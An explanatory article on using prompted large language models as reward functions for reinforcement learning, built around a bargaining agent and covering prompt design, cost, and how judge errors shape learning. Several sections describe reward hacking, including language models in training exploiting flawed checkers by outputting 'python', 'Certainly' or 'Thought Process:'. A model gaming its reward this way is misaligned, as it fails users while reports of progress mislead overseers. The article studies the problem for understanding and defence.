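# Large language models as reward functions for reinforcement learning agents

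## Reward functions and the problem of specifying them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores what it did, and changes so that its later actions score higher. That number is the reward, and the rule that produces it is the reward function. Traditionally, a person either writes the rule by hand or fits it to a large set of human judgements. Large language models, which learn to predict the next word from huge amounts of text, offer another way. The user describes in ordinary language what the agent should do, the model receives a written account of what the agent did, and a simple program turns the model's answer into a reward. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method and tested it with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI.

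### A bargaining agent

One of the tasks in that study is a negotiation between two players, Alice and Bob. In one round they have a book, a hat and three balls to divide. Both can see the items, but each player's point values are private. To Alice the hat is worth 7 points, each ball 1 and the book nothing. To Bob the hat is also worth 7, the book 3 and the balls nothing. If they agree on a split, each gets the points for the items they receive. Otherwise, both get zero.

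Alice is the agent in training, and Bob is a fixed program. Alice's state is the situation she faces, which includes the items, her own price list and the moves so far. Her actions are the moves open to her, such as proposing a split, insisting on one, agreeing or disagreeing. An episode is one whole negotiation, from the opening offer to a deal or a breakdown. Training changes Alice's policy, which is the rule she uses to choose an action in each state. The policy can involve chance. For example, in some state she might ask for the hat and the balls 70% of the time and for the hat alone otherwise.

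In the original game, Alice's reward is her points. She gets 10 if she leaves with the hat and the balls, and 3 if she leaves with the balls alone. This is a per-episode reward, a single number for the whole negotiation, whereas a per-step reward would score every move. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of current practice in training language models, describes per-episode rewards as simpler to specify and harder to exploit, but a weak learning signal because they don't show which moves earned the reward.

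The standard mathematical form for all this is the Markov decision process, which Kwon and colleagues write as ⟨S, A, p, R, γ⟩:

- S is the set of states.
- A is the set of actions.
- p gives the transition probabilities: p(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Bob's behaviour sits inside p, since his reply determines what Alice faces next.
- R is the reward function, which maps a state and an action to a real number.
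- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks rewards arriving later.

The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose Alice closes a 10-point deal on her sixth move and earns nothing before it. With γ = 1 her return is 10. With γ = 0.9 it is 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.9, so a discount below 1 favours quick deals. Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected return, usually written J(π).

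### Why rewards are hard to write

A program can count Alice's points in one line, but her negotiating style is harder to score. Kwon and colleagues imagine two people who each send an agent to negotiate a salary. A working mother who needs a livable wage may want a stubborn agent, while a new hire who hopes to get on well with the company may prefer a versatile one. Versatility has no obvious formula. To check their results, the experimenters wrote one anyway, defining Alice as versatile if she never makes the same proposal twice and stubborn if she keeps repeating one. Such a formula is a true reward, a stand-in for the user objective, which is what the person wants. It is a crude stand-in, because an agent that made six different insulting offers in a row would count as versatile but would not help the new hire get on well with the company.

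Even the thin version is hard to write as a per-step reward. Consider a negotiation with two rounds and two possible offers, X and Y, where the reward depends only on the round and the offer just made. Let x₁ and x₂ be the rewards for offering X in rounds one and two, and y₁ and y₂ those for Y. A versatile Alice offers X then Y, or Y then X, so x₁ + y₂ and y₁ + x₂ must each exceed both x₁ + x₂ and y₁ + y₂. No choice of rewards can satisfy this, because the two good totals add up to x₁ + x₂ + y₁ + y₂, and so do the two bad ones.

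In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved the general result that some tasks can't be captured by any reward that depends only on the current state and action. The difficulty goes away if the state includes everything offered so far, as it does for Alice, but the number of possible histories grows very quickly with the length of the conversation, which makes a reward over histories hard to write or learn. Abel and colleagues also note that people tend to describe tasks in natural language, which is at a different level of abstraction from reward.

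Choosing a reward can be stated as a problem with a right answer. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) adopts an earlier definition of this reward design problem. A designer has a true reward in mind, a model of the world in which the agent will work, a set of reward functions she could write down, and a model of how the agent would behave under each. She has to choose the written reward, or proxy, whose agent scores highest on the true one. Designers get this wrong, mostly because they think of some situations and not others. In the paper's example, an engineer builds a robot for lawns and dirt paths, rewards it for reaching its target quickly while keeping off the grass, and then sends it somewhere with lava, which her reward does not penalize. Kwon and colleagues use the phrase "reward design problem" more narrowly, for the difficulty of balancing several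 objectives, where someone has to decide, for example, how many points Alice should give up for Bob's goodwill.

Reward hacking is scoring well on the reward given while failing the objective it was meant to express. The stock example is a racing boat in a video game, which circled in place collecting points instead of finishing the race. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea precise. Two reward functions are hackable with respect to each other if there are two policies that they rank in opposite order:

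J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the reward function counts only the attic. Cleaning just the attic therefore earns a reward of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms earns 0. The owner values these outcomes at 1 and 2, respectively, so training could push the robot towards the worse one. A reward function that counted the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen would be safe in this house, because any set of clean rooms it ranked above another would be at least as good for the owner.

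Omitting things from a reward function is therefore sometimes harmless, but not often. Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant, which makes it useless for training. Practically every approximate reward is hackable in this sense, so hackability alone is not an objection to any particular way of obtaining one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly argues that hackability does not determine whether the policy that training actually produces is good, bad or disastrous. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead counts a policy as reward hacking when its true reward falls below that of some base policy, such as typical human driving. An advantage of this definition is that an experimenter who knows the true reward can measure whether a policy meets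 it.

### Learning the reward from people

When nobody can write the reward, people can still recognise good behaviour, and a model can learn to predict their judgements. This is called a learned reward model, and its simplest form is a classifier. People label finished negotiations "yes" if Alice was stubborn and "no" if she was not, and training adjusts a neural network's internal numbers, or weights, until its outputs match the labels. The network then labels the negotiations Alice produces during her own training, and its output, 1 or 0, is her reward. Kwon and colleagues built a small network of this kind as the supervised baseline for judging a prompted reward.

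The other common form learns from comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, started from the cost of the alternative: agents may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and no one can afford a human scoring all of it. They showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Their reward model assigns a number to every step, and the total over a clip predicts the choice through the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. If the totals are T₁ and T₂, then

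P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(T₁) / (exp(T₁) + exp(T₂))

For example, suppose Alice varies her offers in one short negotiation, and the model's rewards for her moves add up to 2. In another she repeats herself, and they add up to 1. The predicted chance that a user who likes versatility prefers the varied negotiation is e² / (e² + e¹), or 7.39 / 10.11, about 73%. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the user's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the user preferred the varied negotiation and 1.31 if not. The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals, so totals of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. Elo ratings in chess similarly convert a difference in points into a chance of winning. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless raters by assuming that one answer in ten is a coin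 toss, which lowers the 73% to 71% and keeps every prediction at or below 95%.

The raters took three to five seconds per comparison, so the 700 comparisons that Christiano and colleagues collected for a simulated robotics task amount to less than an hour of work. But reading a negotiation takes longer than watching a two-second clip, and a new user who wants a different style has to provide new comparisons. A learned reward is also still a proxy for what the user wants. Skalse and colleagues cite a robot that moved between the camera and an object instead of grasping the object, and its reward model rewarded it anyway.

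### Prompting instead of training

A prompted reward requires no training of a reward model. It relies on the ability of large language models to perform a task specified in the prompt, the text they receive as input, without any change to their weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, documented this ability. Until then, adapting a language model to a task usually meant fine-tuning, or further training on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no examples. A few-shot prompt adds worked examples, typically 10 to 100 in the paper's tests. The paper called a prompt with a single example "one-shot", but work on rewards uses "few-shot" for that case too.

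A user can specify a reward with a zero-shot prompt, which names or describes the objective, or a few-shot prompt, which shows it through labelled episodes. Kwon and colleagues used zero-shot prompts for concepts with a settled meaning, such as Pareto-optimality (no player can do better without another doing worse), and few-shot prompts for objectives that a user would struggle to define, such as versatility.

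A handful of examples can be enough for a large language model, but a network trained from scratch needs many more, because a few examples are compatible with many rules. Given three labelled negotiations, the "yes" cases might be the stubborn ones, the long ones, or the ones where Bob moved first. Training from scratch gives a network little basis for favouring the first rule over the others. The supervised baseline in the bargaining task fitted its three training examples perfectly, but this is little evidence that it would label a fourth correctly.

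A pretrained model comes with preferences among rules. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, a paper whose first author is also the second author of the 2023 reward study, argued that predicting the next word across long documents forces a model to infer what sort of document it is reading. They call this hidden variable a concept. Given a prompt, the model's answer is then an average over concepts, weighted by how well each fits:

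p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

If "stubborn" and "competitive" start with equal weight and each example is four times as probable under "stubborn", then after three examples the odds are 4³, or 64 to 1, and "stubborn" has over 98% of the weight. The model had already learned what stubbornness is, and the examples only increase the weight on it.

Xie and colleagues proved this theory for artificial documents from a simple statistical source and tested it on a small synthetic dataset, not on GPT-3. The theory also assumes that the model has already learned the concept behind the prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that the range of tasks behind the training determines what a few examples can reveal. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) derives a trade-off in which giving more weight to unusual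 cases in pretraining makes the right task easier to select but hurts performance on new tasks when training data is limited. If a user has an unusual idea of "versatile", the model might well apply the ordinary one instead.

*Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which few-shot prompts with random labels worked nearly as well as prompts with correct ones. Two users can label the same three negotiations in opposite ways, and then only the labels show how their preferences differ. A language model that ignored the labels would fail as a reward function because it would train the same agent for both users.

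Theory does not settle whether an agent trained on rewards from a prompted language model does what the user wanted, or whether it does so more often than an agent trained on a learned reward model. An experiment can answer both questions if it gives the same examples to a language model and to a small reward network trained from scratch, trains one agent on each reward, and checks both agents against a true reward that is not in the prompt.

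## How a prompt is turned into a reward

A reinforcement learning algorithm produces states and actions and needs a number as a reward, whereas a language model takes in and produces text. Kwon and colleagues convert between the two with two small programs and leave the rest of the training unchanged, so their method works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. For one-step games they used DQN, which learns to predict the return from each possible action. For the negotiation they used REINFORCE, which makes actions that preceded a high reward more likely.

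### The four-part prompt

The prompt, written ρ (rho), consists of four strings joined end to end:

- ρ₁ describes the task, such as the rules of the game.
- ρ₂ conveys the user objective, through labelled examples or a description.
- ρ₃ is a written account of what the agent did.
- ρ₄ asks whether the behaviour in ρ₃ meets the objective in ρ₂.

The user specifies the objective once, before training begins. The task description and the question don't change either, so only ρ₃ differs from one episode to the next. A program called a parser, f, writes ρ₃ from the states and actions. It can describe the final state, the final action or the whole sequence of moves. A second parser, g, reads the model's answer and returns 1 or 0. With "+" for joining text, the reward is

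r = g(LLM(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + f(s, a) + ρ₄))

In each round of training, the agent plays an episode, f describes it, the language model answers the question, g extracts the reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the agent's weights.

The Ultimatum Game is the simplest of the study's tasks. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects. A rejection leaves both with nothing. The agent plays the responder. Suppose there is $10 to split and the user wants the agent to reject any offer below 30%. A complete prompt in the study's format, with new wording and amounts, could look like this:

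| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| ρ₁, task | Two players have $10 to divide. Player 1 offers a split. If Player 2 turns it down, neither gets any money. |
| ρ₂, objective | Player 1 keeps $8.50 and offers $1.50. Player 2 turns it down. Is this a good outcome? Player 2 would get $1.50, which is less than $3, so turning it down is right. Yes. |
| ρ₃, episode | Player 1 keeps $9.20 and offers $0.80. Player 2 turns it down. |
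| ρ₄, question | Is this a good outcome? |

A correct answer would be "Player 2 would get $0.80, which is less than $3, so turning it down is right. Yes." The parser g finds the "Yes" and returns 1. If the agent had accepted the $0.80, the correct answer would end in "No", and the reward would be 0.

Kwon and colleagues wrote two versions of this prompt, one with ten examples labelled only "Yes" or "No" and one with a single example and an explanation. In both, the question defines a desirable outcome as one where the responder punishes the proposer's selfishness, so the model mainly has to work out how small an offer must be to count as selfish. In the ten-example version, it can infer this only from the labels. The explanation in the single-example version compares the offer with $3, which nearly states the rule. A correct answer there shows that the model can apply a cut-off to a new offer,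 which is easier than inferring one from a user's choices.

The order of the answer also matters. Language models generate text from left to right, so reasoning can influence a verdict only if it comes before it. The single-example Ultimatum prompt puts the reasoning first, with the phrase "Let's think step by step". The bargaining prompt puts the verdict first and the reason after it ("Yes, because ..."), so the reason the model gives can't change its verdict, although the explanations in the examples can still help convey the objective to the model.

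The task description seems to be the most dispensable part of the prompt. When Kwon and colleagues removed it from the single-example Ultimatum prompt, labelling accuracy rose by 8% on average and agent accuracy by 9%. Removing it from the ten-example prompt lowered them by 4.4% and 5.3%. They concluded that the description had no clear effect. The game is a weak test, though, because it is well known and its rules were probably in GPT-3's training data. A description may matter more for a task that is absent from the training data.

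### From an answer to a number

At each point in its answer, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice among them is. Kwon and colleagues used the GPT-3 version text-davinci-002 at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable piece, so the same episode should always earn the same reward.

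They wrote f and g by hand for each task. Because the labels in the examples are "Yes" and "No", the model usually answers in the same form, and g only has to search for those words. When g found neither, which they report was rare, they skipped the episode during training and left it out of the evaluation. Giving a 0 instead would have penalized the agent for the language model's phrasing. Labelling accuracy therefore covers only the answers that g could read. The matrix games used zero-shot prompts, which have no examples to set a format, and the answers varied so much that they read them by hand. This is practical for a few dozen saved answers but not for thousands produced during training.

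The reward is also coarse. If the user wants a versatile negotiator, Alice gets a 0 whether she repeats one offer or ten. Kwon and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest using the model's probabilities for its answer instead. If the model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.7, the reward could be 0.7. This would separate near misses from clear failures, but only as far as the probabilities track how close a negotiation came to what the user wanted.

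### Stored answers

Kwon and colleagues had limited access to GPT-3, so for the one-step games they collected its answers in batches and saved them. In the Ultimatum Game, they generated 50 proposals, stored the model's responses to them, and used those responses as the reward while the agent trained for 10,000 steps. Each step is a complete game, so querying the model every time would have taken 10,000 calls instead of 50. One answer per proposal can cover both of the agent's choices, because if rejecting an offer is right then accepting it is wrong. Asking about each choice separately would still have taken only 100 calls.

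In the matrix games, two players each choose one of two actions, which makes four possible outcomes. The prompt lists all four outcomes instead of an episode, and the model picks those that satisfy a concept such as greatest total welfare. In the study's version of the game Chicken, the payoffs to the two players are (2, 2), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (0, 0). The first three tie for the greatest total, 4, so a correct answer gives them a reward of 1 and the last a reward of 0. These four rewards are used for all 500 training steps.

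If a stored answer is wrong, the error repeats every time the agent meets that case. Storage also helps only when cases recur. Negotiations rarely repeat exactly, because the items, private values and moves all vary, so the language model had to judge new transcripts while the bargaining agent, Alice, trained. Alice had already learned to imitate human negotiators, and the reinforcement learning was a single pass through 250 sets of items and values, with one negotiation for each. That comes to about 250 calls to the language model, far fewer than the Ultimatum Game would have needed without storage.

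Many tasks fall between these extremes. *LLM-Guided Dynamic Action Spaces for Synthesizable Molecular Optimization* (2026) describes an agent trained to improve molecules step by step, with a language model proposing the possible reactions. The system stored those proposals and reused them whenever the agent returned to a molecule. Across 14 tasks, stored proposals answered 15,702 of 27,828 requests (56.4%), and a task took 40 hours instead of an estimated 70. The system stored actions rather than rewards, but the saving in either case depends on how often the agent returns to a situation it has already seen.

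How much this matters depends on the cost and speed of each call. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) estimates that a GPT-4 call costs roughly $0.01 to $0.10 and takes 1 to 10 seconds, and concludes that calling the model at every step, or even every episode, becomes prohibitive. At those rates, 10,000 consecutive calls would cost $100 to $1,000 and take about 3 to 28 hours, while 50 would cost at most $5 and take less than ten minutes.

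Smaller models have since made the money less of an obstacle. Providers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the whole prompt has to go in every time, but as *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes, providers bill text that they have already cached separately from new input. This suits the four-part prompt, because the long fixed portion comes first. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) lists the prices of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, in May 2026: $0.75 per million tokens of new input, $0.075 for cached input and $4.50 for output. Take a prompt with 1,000 cached tokens and 200 new ones, and an answer of 50 tokens:

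(1,000 × $0.075 + 200 × $0.75 + 50 × $4.50) / 1,000,000 = $0.00045

Ten thousand such calls cost $4.50, or about $25 if the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning each time. "Prohibitive" therefore seems too strong a description of the price in general, at least for tasks that a small model can judge. The delay is harder to remove, since the agent has to wait for its reward and a simulated game may take a fraction of a millisecond.

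### When the reward arrives

An Ultimatum Game or a matrix game ends after one action, so the per-step reward and the per-episode reward are the same. They differ in the bargaining task, where a negotiation can last up to 100 timesteps. The language model evaluates each negotiation once, at the end, from a transcript that includes the items, both players' private values, every move and the final points, so the agent gets no reward from the model until then.

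REINFORCE spreads this single number over the moves. It changes the policy's weights, θ (theta), in proportion to

Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where Gₜ is the return from move t onwards and the term after it is the direction that makes that move more likely. With no discounting, Gₜ is the same for every move in the negotiation, either 1 or 0. In this plain form a 0 changes nothing, and Alice learns only from her successes. Programmers usually subtract the average reward first. If 40% of negotiations earn a 1, a success then counts as +0.6 and a failure as −0.4.

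A single verdict at the end of a negotiation makes all of Alice's moves in it more likely or all of them less likely. Suppose she makes the same offer five times and then agrees to Bob's counter-offer, and the model answers that she was stubborn. Her final agreement gets as much credit as her repeated offers. Such errors tend to cancel out over many negotiations, because Alice agrees in both stubborn and non-stubborn ones, but this takes time, and longer conversations have more moves to sort out. However, a verdict at the end suits objectives like stubbornness and versatility, which depend on the whole conversation.

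### Denser and cheaper signals

Several methods give the agent more frequent rewards or call the language model less often. The table compares them for a run of 1,000 negotiations, with ten moves by Alice in each.

| Source of the reward | What the environment must supply | Language model calls |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict per episode | A written account of each finished episode | 1,000 |
| A score at every step | A written account after every move | 10,000 |
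| An episode score shared among its steps | A transcript with separate moves | 1,000, or 2,000 if a second call sets the shares |
| Preferences that train a reward model | A collection of recorded situations to compare | One per comparison, however long the agent trains |
| Reward code | Variables that a program can read | One, plus one for each revision |
| Embedding similarity | Text or images that an encoder can process | None, but 10,000 runs of a small encoder |

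Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, defined and compared four of these options: direct scores, preferences, code and embeddings. For direct scores, they described the current situation to the model and asked it for a number from 0 to 5, with higher numbers for more progress towards the goal. For an objective like stubbornness, the description would have to include Alice's earlier offers.

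Giving a reward equal to the score at every step can also encourage stalling. Alice would collect 60 points by staying at a score of 3 for twenty moves, but at most 20 by reaching a 5 and closing the deal on her fourth move. One remedy is to reward her only for the change in score since the previous move. Without discounting, her total reward then depends only on her starting and final scores.

Querying a language model at every step can take many calls, even on a small task. In *MIRA*, Nourzad and Joe-Wong (2026) ran several methods on a small grid world where an agent has to find a key and open a door among distracting objects. One method queried a language model on every combination of state, action and reward in its training batches and made more than 500 calls before the policy settled. That model was a teacher, not a reward function, but scoring every step would require calls just as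 often. Nourzad and Joe-Wong also argue that an agent that relies on constant advice may adapt poorly if the model becomes unavailable.

A compromise is to call the language model every few steps. *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control* (2026) describes an agent that searches for inputs on which a language model managing a computer network performs far below the best possible solution. The reward is the size of that gap. Because the gap is slow to measure, the system measures it only every k steps, or sooner if the input has changed a lot, and repeats the latest value in between. With k = 10, the 10,000 calls in the table would fall to 1,000. This works for quantities that change gradually, but not for versatility, because a single repeated offer turns a "Yes" into a "No" and the agent could keep collecting the old reward for several moves.

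An episode score can be divided among the agent's moves, though it is still decided only at the end. If the score is R and the shares w₁, w₂, … add up to 1, move t receives wₜR. Equal shares add no information about which moves mattered. Suppose Alice makes the same offer five times, then agrees, and receives a score of 1 for stubbornness. A better division might give a quarter to each of the four repetitions and nothing to the opening offer or the agreement, so that agreeing earns no credit for stubbornness. Somebody has to decide the shares, and some later systems for training conversational agents use a language model for this too. A mistake in the shares can mislead the agent even when the score is right.

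With preferences, the language model replaces the human raters used by Christiano and colleagues. It compares two recorded situations and picks the one that shows more progress, or says that neither does. These answers are used to train a reward model through the Bradley-Terry formula. Klissarov and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each side, so the penalty for a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when both situations have the same reward. If the reward model gives one situation a 73% chance of winning, the penalty is 0.81, the average of the penalties for a win by that situation (0.31) and by the other (1.31). They drew situations at random from throughout episodes, not only from the endings, so the trained model could score any step.

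The language model is asked for preferences only while the comparisons are being collected, so training the agent for ten times as long requires no more calls. However, the comparisons cover only the behaviour in the recordings. As the agent improves, it may reach situations unlike any of them, and collecting new comparisons requires more calls. The choice of what to compare also matters. To discourage repetition, Klissarov and colleagues showed the model pairs of sequences instead of pairs of single observations.

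With reward code, the language model writes a program that computes the reward, so the model isn't needed in the training loop. Running the program takes almost no computation. To reward versatility, it could be a few lines that check whether any of Alice's offers occurs twice, which is how Kwon and colleagues defined their true reward. But the program needs variables to work on. A list of offers is easy to supply, but no variable in the game corresponds to "considerate", and another program must extract variables from a camera image before the reward code can use them. In tests by Klissarov and colleagues, the versions of reward code that came close to the performance of preference-based rewards relied on a leading commercial model, together with expert demonstrations or specialist knowledge of the task.

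The single call in the table is also a best case. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* that good reward code often takes human help, many queries or repeated training runs. The repeated runs can take the most compute, because testing ten candidate programs this way means training ten agents. In Nourzad and Joe-Wong's grid world, a method based on reward code requested new code for every room layout and made over 50 calls.

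Embedding similarity needs no written answer. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network, the encoder, produces from a text or an image, with similar inputs getting similar lists. The user describes the goal in a sentence, and the reward is the cosine similarity between the goal's list u and the current observation's list v:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) is 24 / 25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries. Klissarov and colleagues used a small sentence encoder for text and CLIP, a model that maps images and captions to comparable vectors, for pictures. The agent gets a graded reward at every step, and there is no answer to parse. However, behavior can resemble the goal without meeting it. For example, a transcript full of talk about compromise could score well against the sentence "Alice is willing to compromise"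 even if she never gives anything up.

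## What wrong labels do to the agent that learns from them

A judge here means the language model together with the program that reads its answer. Any judge will sometimes give a false positive (a reward of 1 for behaviour that does not meet the objective) or a false negative (a reward of 0 for behaviour that does). Labelling accuracy counts both errors together and ignores which episodes they fall on, so an agent can learn the right policy from a judge that is wrong 20% of the time and the wrong policy from one that is wrong 7% of the time.

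### Errors that depend only on the true label

Let y be the true label of an episode: 1 if the episode satisfies the true reward and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the judge rewards a good episode with probability t and a bad one with probability f, and nothing else about the episode affects these chances. The expected reward is then t when y = 1 and f when y = 0, or in one line

E[r | y] = f + (t − f)y

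A policy that succeeds in a share s of its episodes earns an average reward of f + (t − f)s. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a policy that succeeds 60% of the time earns 0.62 and one that succeeds 50% of the time earns 0.55. As long as t is greater than f, average reward rises with the success rate, so all policies rank in the same order under the judge as under the true reward.

Wrong labels make the agent learn more slowly. The gap between the two policies has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.07, and the average REINFORCE update shrinks by the same factor, t − f. (The constant f doesn't affect the average update, because it raises the reward of every episode equally.) If the random variation in the rewards stays about the same, the agent needs roughly 1/(t − f)² times as many episodes, which is about twice as many when t − f is 0.7 and 25 times as many when it is 0.2. When t = f, the rewards carry no information,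 and when t < f, the agent learns the opposite of what the user wants.

Most experiments on wrong labels train language models on mathematics and code, where a program or another model checks each answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such checkers. In one of them, the experimenters reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, so t was 0.6 and f was 0.4. The model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But a different model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, although t − f was 0.4 and the formula predicts slow learning at worst. The formula describes the average direction of learning, and a particular training run can still become unstable.

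### Why a per-step reward can favour delay

The argument above assumes one label per episode. With a label at every step, the constant f no longer drops out, because it is added more times in longer episodes.

Suppose Alice could close a good deal now, which would end the negotiation and earn t on average. If she first makes one pointless move, she earns f for that move and then γt for the deal. The delay is worth it if f + γt > t, or

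f > (1 − γ)t

With γ = 0.99 and t = 0.9, the threshold is 0.009, so a judge that wrongly rewards just 1% of pointless moves makes waiting more rewarding than closing. The same comparison holds on the next move, so Alice never closes. Without discounting, any f above zero has this effect. At f = 0.1, for example, fifty pointless moves earn an average total of 5, compared with 0.9 for closing a good deal immediately.

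If t, the average reward for good behaviour, and f, the average reward for bad behaviour, are known, a program can correct the reward by replacing r with (r − f)/(t − f). The corrected reward averages 1 for good behaviour and 0 for bad, so pointless moves earn nothing on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give false positives and false negatives separate rates and test two corrections for them. Both improved training, and one, called the forward correction, was more stable under heavy noise. Someone still has to measure the error rates, and those rates have to be the same for every kind of bad behaviour.

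### Errors that depend on the behaviour

Usually they are not the same. Suppose the user wants a versatile Alice, one who never makes the same proposal twice, but the judge wrongly answers "Yes" when she alternates between two offers, because each offer differs from the last. Suppose also that this pattern is rare in the test set.

| Behaviour | Share of test set | Chance of a reward | Labelling accuracy |
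|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | 98%, together with the next row | 95% | 95% |
| Not versatile, in any other way | | 5% | 95% |
| Alternates between two offers | 2% | 99% | 1% |

Overall labelling accuracy is 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.931, or about 93%. Yet a policy that always alternates gets an average reward of 0.99 per negotiation, while a perfectly versatile one gets 0.95, so the policy with the highest reward has an agent accuracy of zero. A judge that is right only 80% of the time on every kind of behaviour would give versatility an average reward of 0.80 and alternating 0.20, so the policy the user wants would get the highest reward. The correction doesn't help here either. With t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, it turns 0.99 into 1.04 and 0.95 into 1, so alternating still gets the higher reward.

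Test results give little warning of the damage because the test set weights behaviours by how often they occur there, and training changes how often they occur. A false positive only does damage, however, if the agent finds it during training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, who planted false positives in a checker for arithmetic answers. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the share of correct answers after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When it accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", the share was 64.3%. A false positive that worked only half the time did no such harm, because its reward was too small compared with the reward for honest answers. The damage depended on how much more reward the false positive gave than honest answers did, and on how often the untrained model already produced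 answers that triggered it.

By that standard, Alice would learn the alternating trick slowly, because it earns only 0.04 more than versatility. If she starts out using it in 2% of negotiations, 250 negotiations at that rate would contain about five examples. Short training could easily stop before she learns to favor the trick, and longer training would then make her worse.

An agent's average reward can rise while its true success rate falls, so someone watching only the reward could mistake the decline for progress. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses a fixed judge that accepts all correct behaviour and some incorrect behaviour. If the judge accepts a share p of episodes, and a share q of the accepted episodes are failures, the true success rate is p(1 − q). Suppose p rises from 0.60 to 0.70 during training while q rises from 0.10 to 0.30. The average reward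 rises by 0.10, but the success rate falls from 0.54 to 0.49.

Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect this from the training record alone. If the same judge gives identical rewards in two cases, one where every accepted episode is good and one where some are not, the agent learns identically and the records match. Telling the cases apart requires outside information about correctness, such as a person's review of a sample of the rewarded negotiations. In their experiments, including one with a language model, adding a correction based on such audits reduced accepted errors and raised correctness. Occasional checking may not be enough, though. According to Gupta and Joshi, preventing collapse in Egashira and colleagues' experiment took a trusted checker on every second training step.

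An agent's access to the judge also limits which of the judge's mistakes it can exploit. Gupta and Joshi report that a language model in training learned to exploit a judge that accepted empty openings, and 94% of its outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". Alice can't do this because her moves are proposals and replies, and a parser writes the transcript. She can exploit only the judge's mistakes about patterns of moves.

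### Why repeated errors do not average out

If the judge's errors were independent each time, an agent that met the same situation often enough would receive an average reward close to f + (t − f)y and learn the right behavior. At temperature 0, however, the judge gives the same episode the same label every time, so its errors repeat and more training reinforces them.

In the Ultimatum Game with stored answers, each proposal comes up about 200 times during training. If the stored answers to three proposals are wrong, an agent that learns a separate response to each proposal will learn the wrong response to those three. A neural network shares its weights between proposals, so it may still learn the right response to a wrongly labelled proposal if the labels on similar proposals are correct. This is probably also how a model could learn mathematics with the labels reversed on 40% of the questions,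 because the errors were fixed for each question but followed no pattern across questions. If the wrong labels cluster just below the user's 30% cut-off, the network will instead learn a lower cut-off.

Raising the temperature does little to correct wrong labels. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for a bad negotiation, repeated sampling gives an average reward near 0.9, which is still wrong. Taking a majority vote over many samples doesn't help either, because for a one-word answer it gives the same label as temperature 0.

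### False positives against false negatives

In the simple formula the two kinds of error are interchangeable, because only t − f matters, but they add different amounts of noise. A judge with t = 1 and f = 0.3 has the same t − f as one with t = 0.7 and f = 0. If Alice succeeds in 5% of her negotiations, the first judge rewards 33.5% of them, and only 15% of the rewarded ones are successes. The second rewards 3.5%, all of them successes, so Alice learns much faster from it. If she succeeds in 95% of negotiations, the advantage reverses, because the first judge gives a 0 only to real failures. False positives are therefore worse when success is rare, as it usually is early in training on a hard task. Gupta and Joshi cite a code generation test by Rad and colleagues that fixed t − f at 0.3. The final score was 20.8 with clean rewards, 16.0 when most errors were false negatives, and 14.6 when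 most were false positives.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, make the strongest case that false positives do more harm than false negatives. They studied rewards based on embedding similarity between an instruction and the agent's recent behaviour, not on answers from a prompted language model. Their results are evidence about how false positives affect an agent, but not about how often a prompted model produces them.

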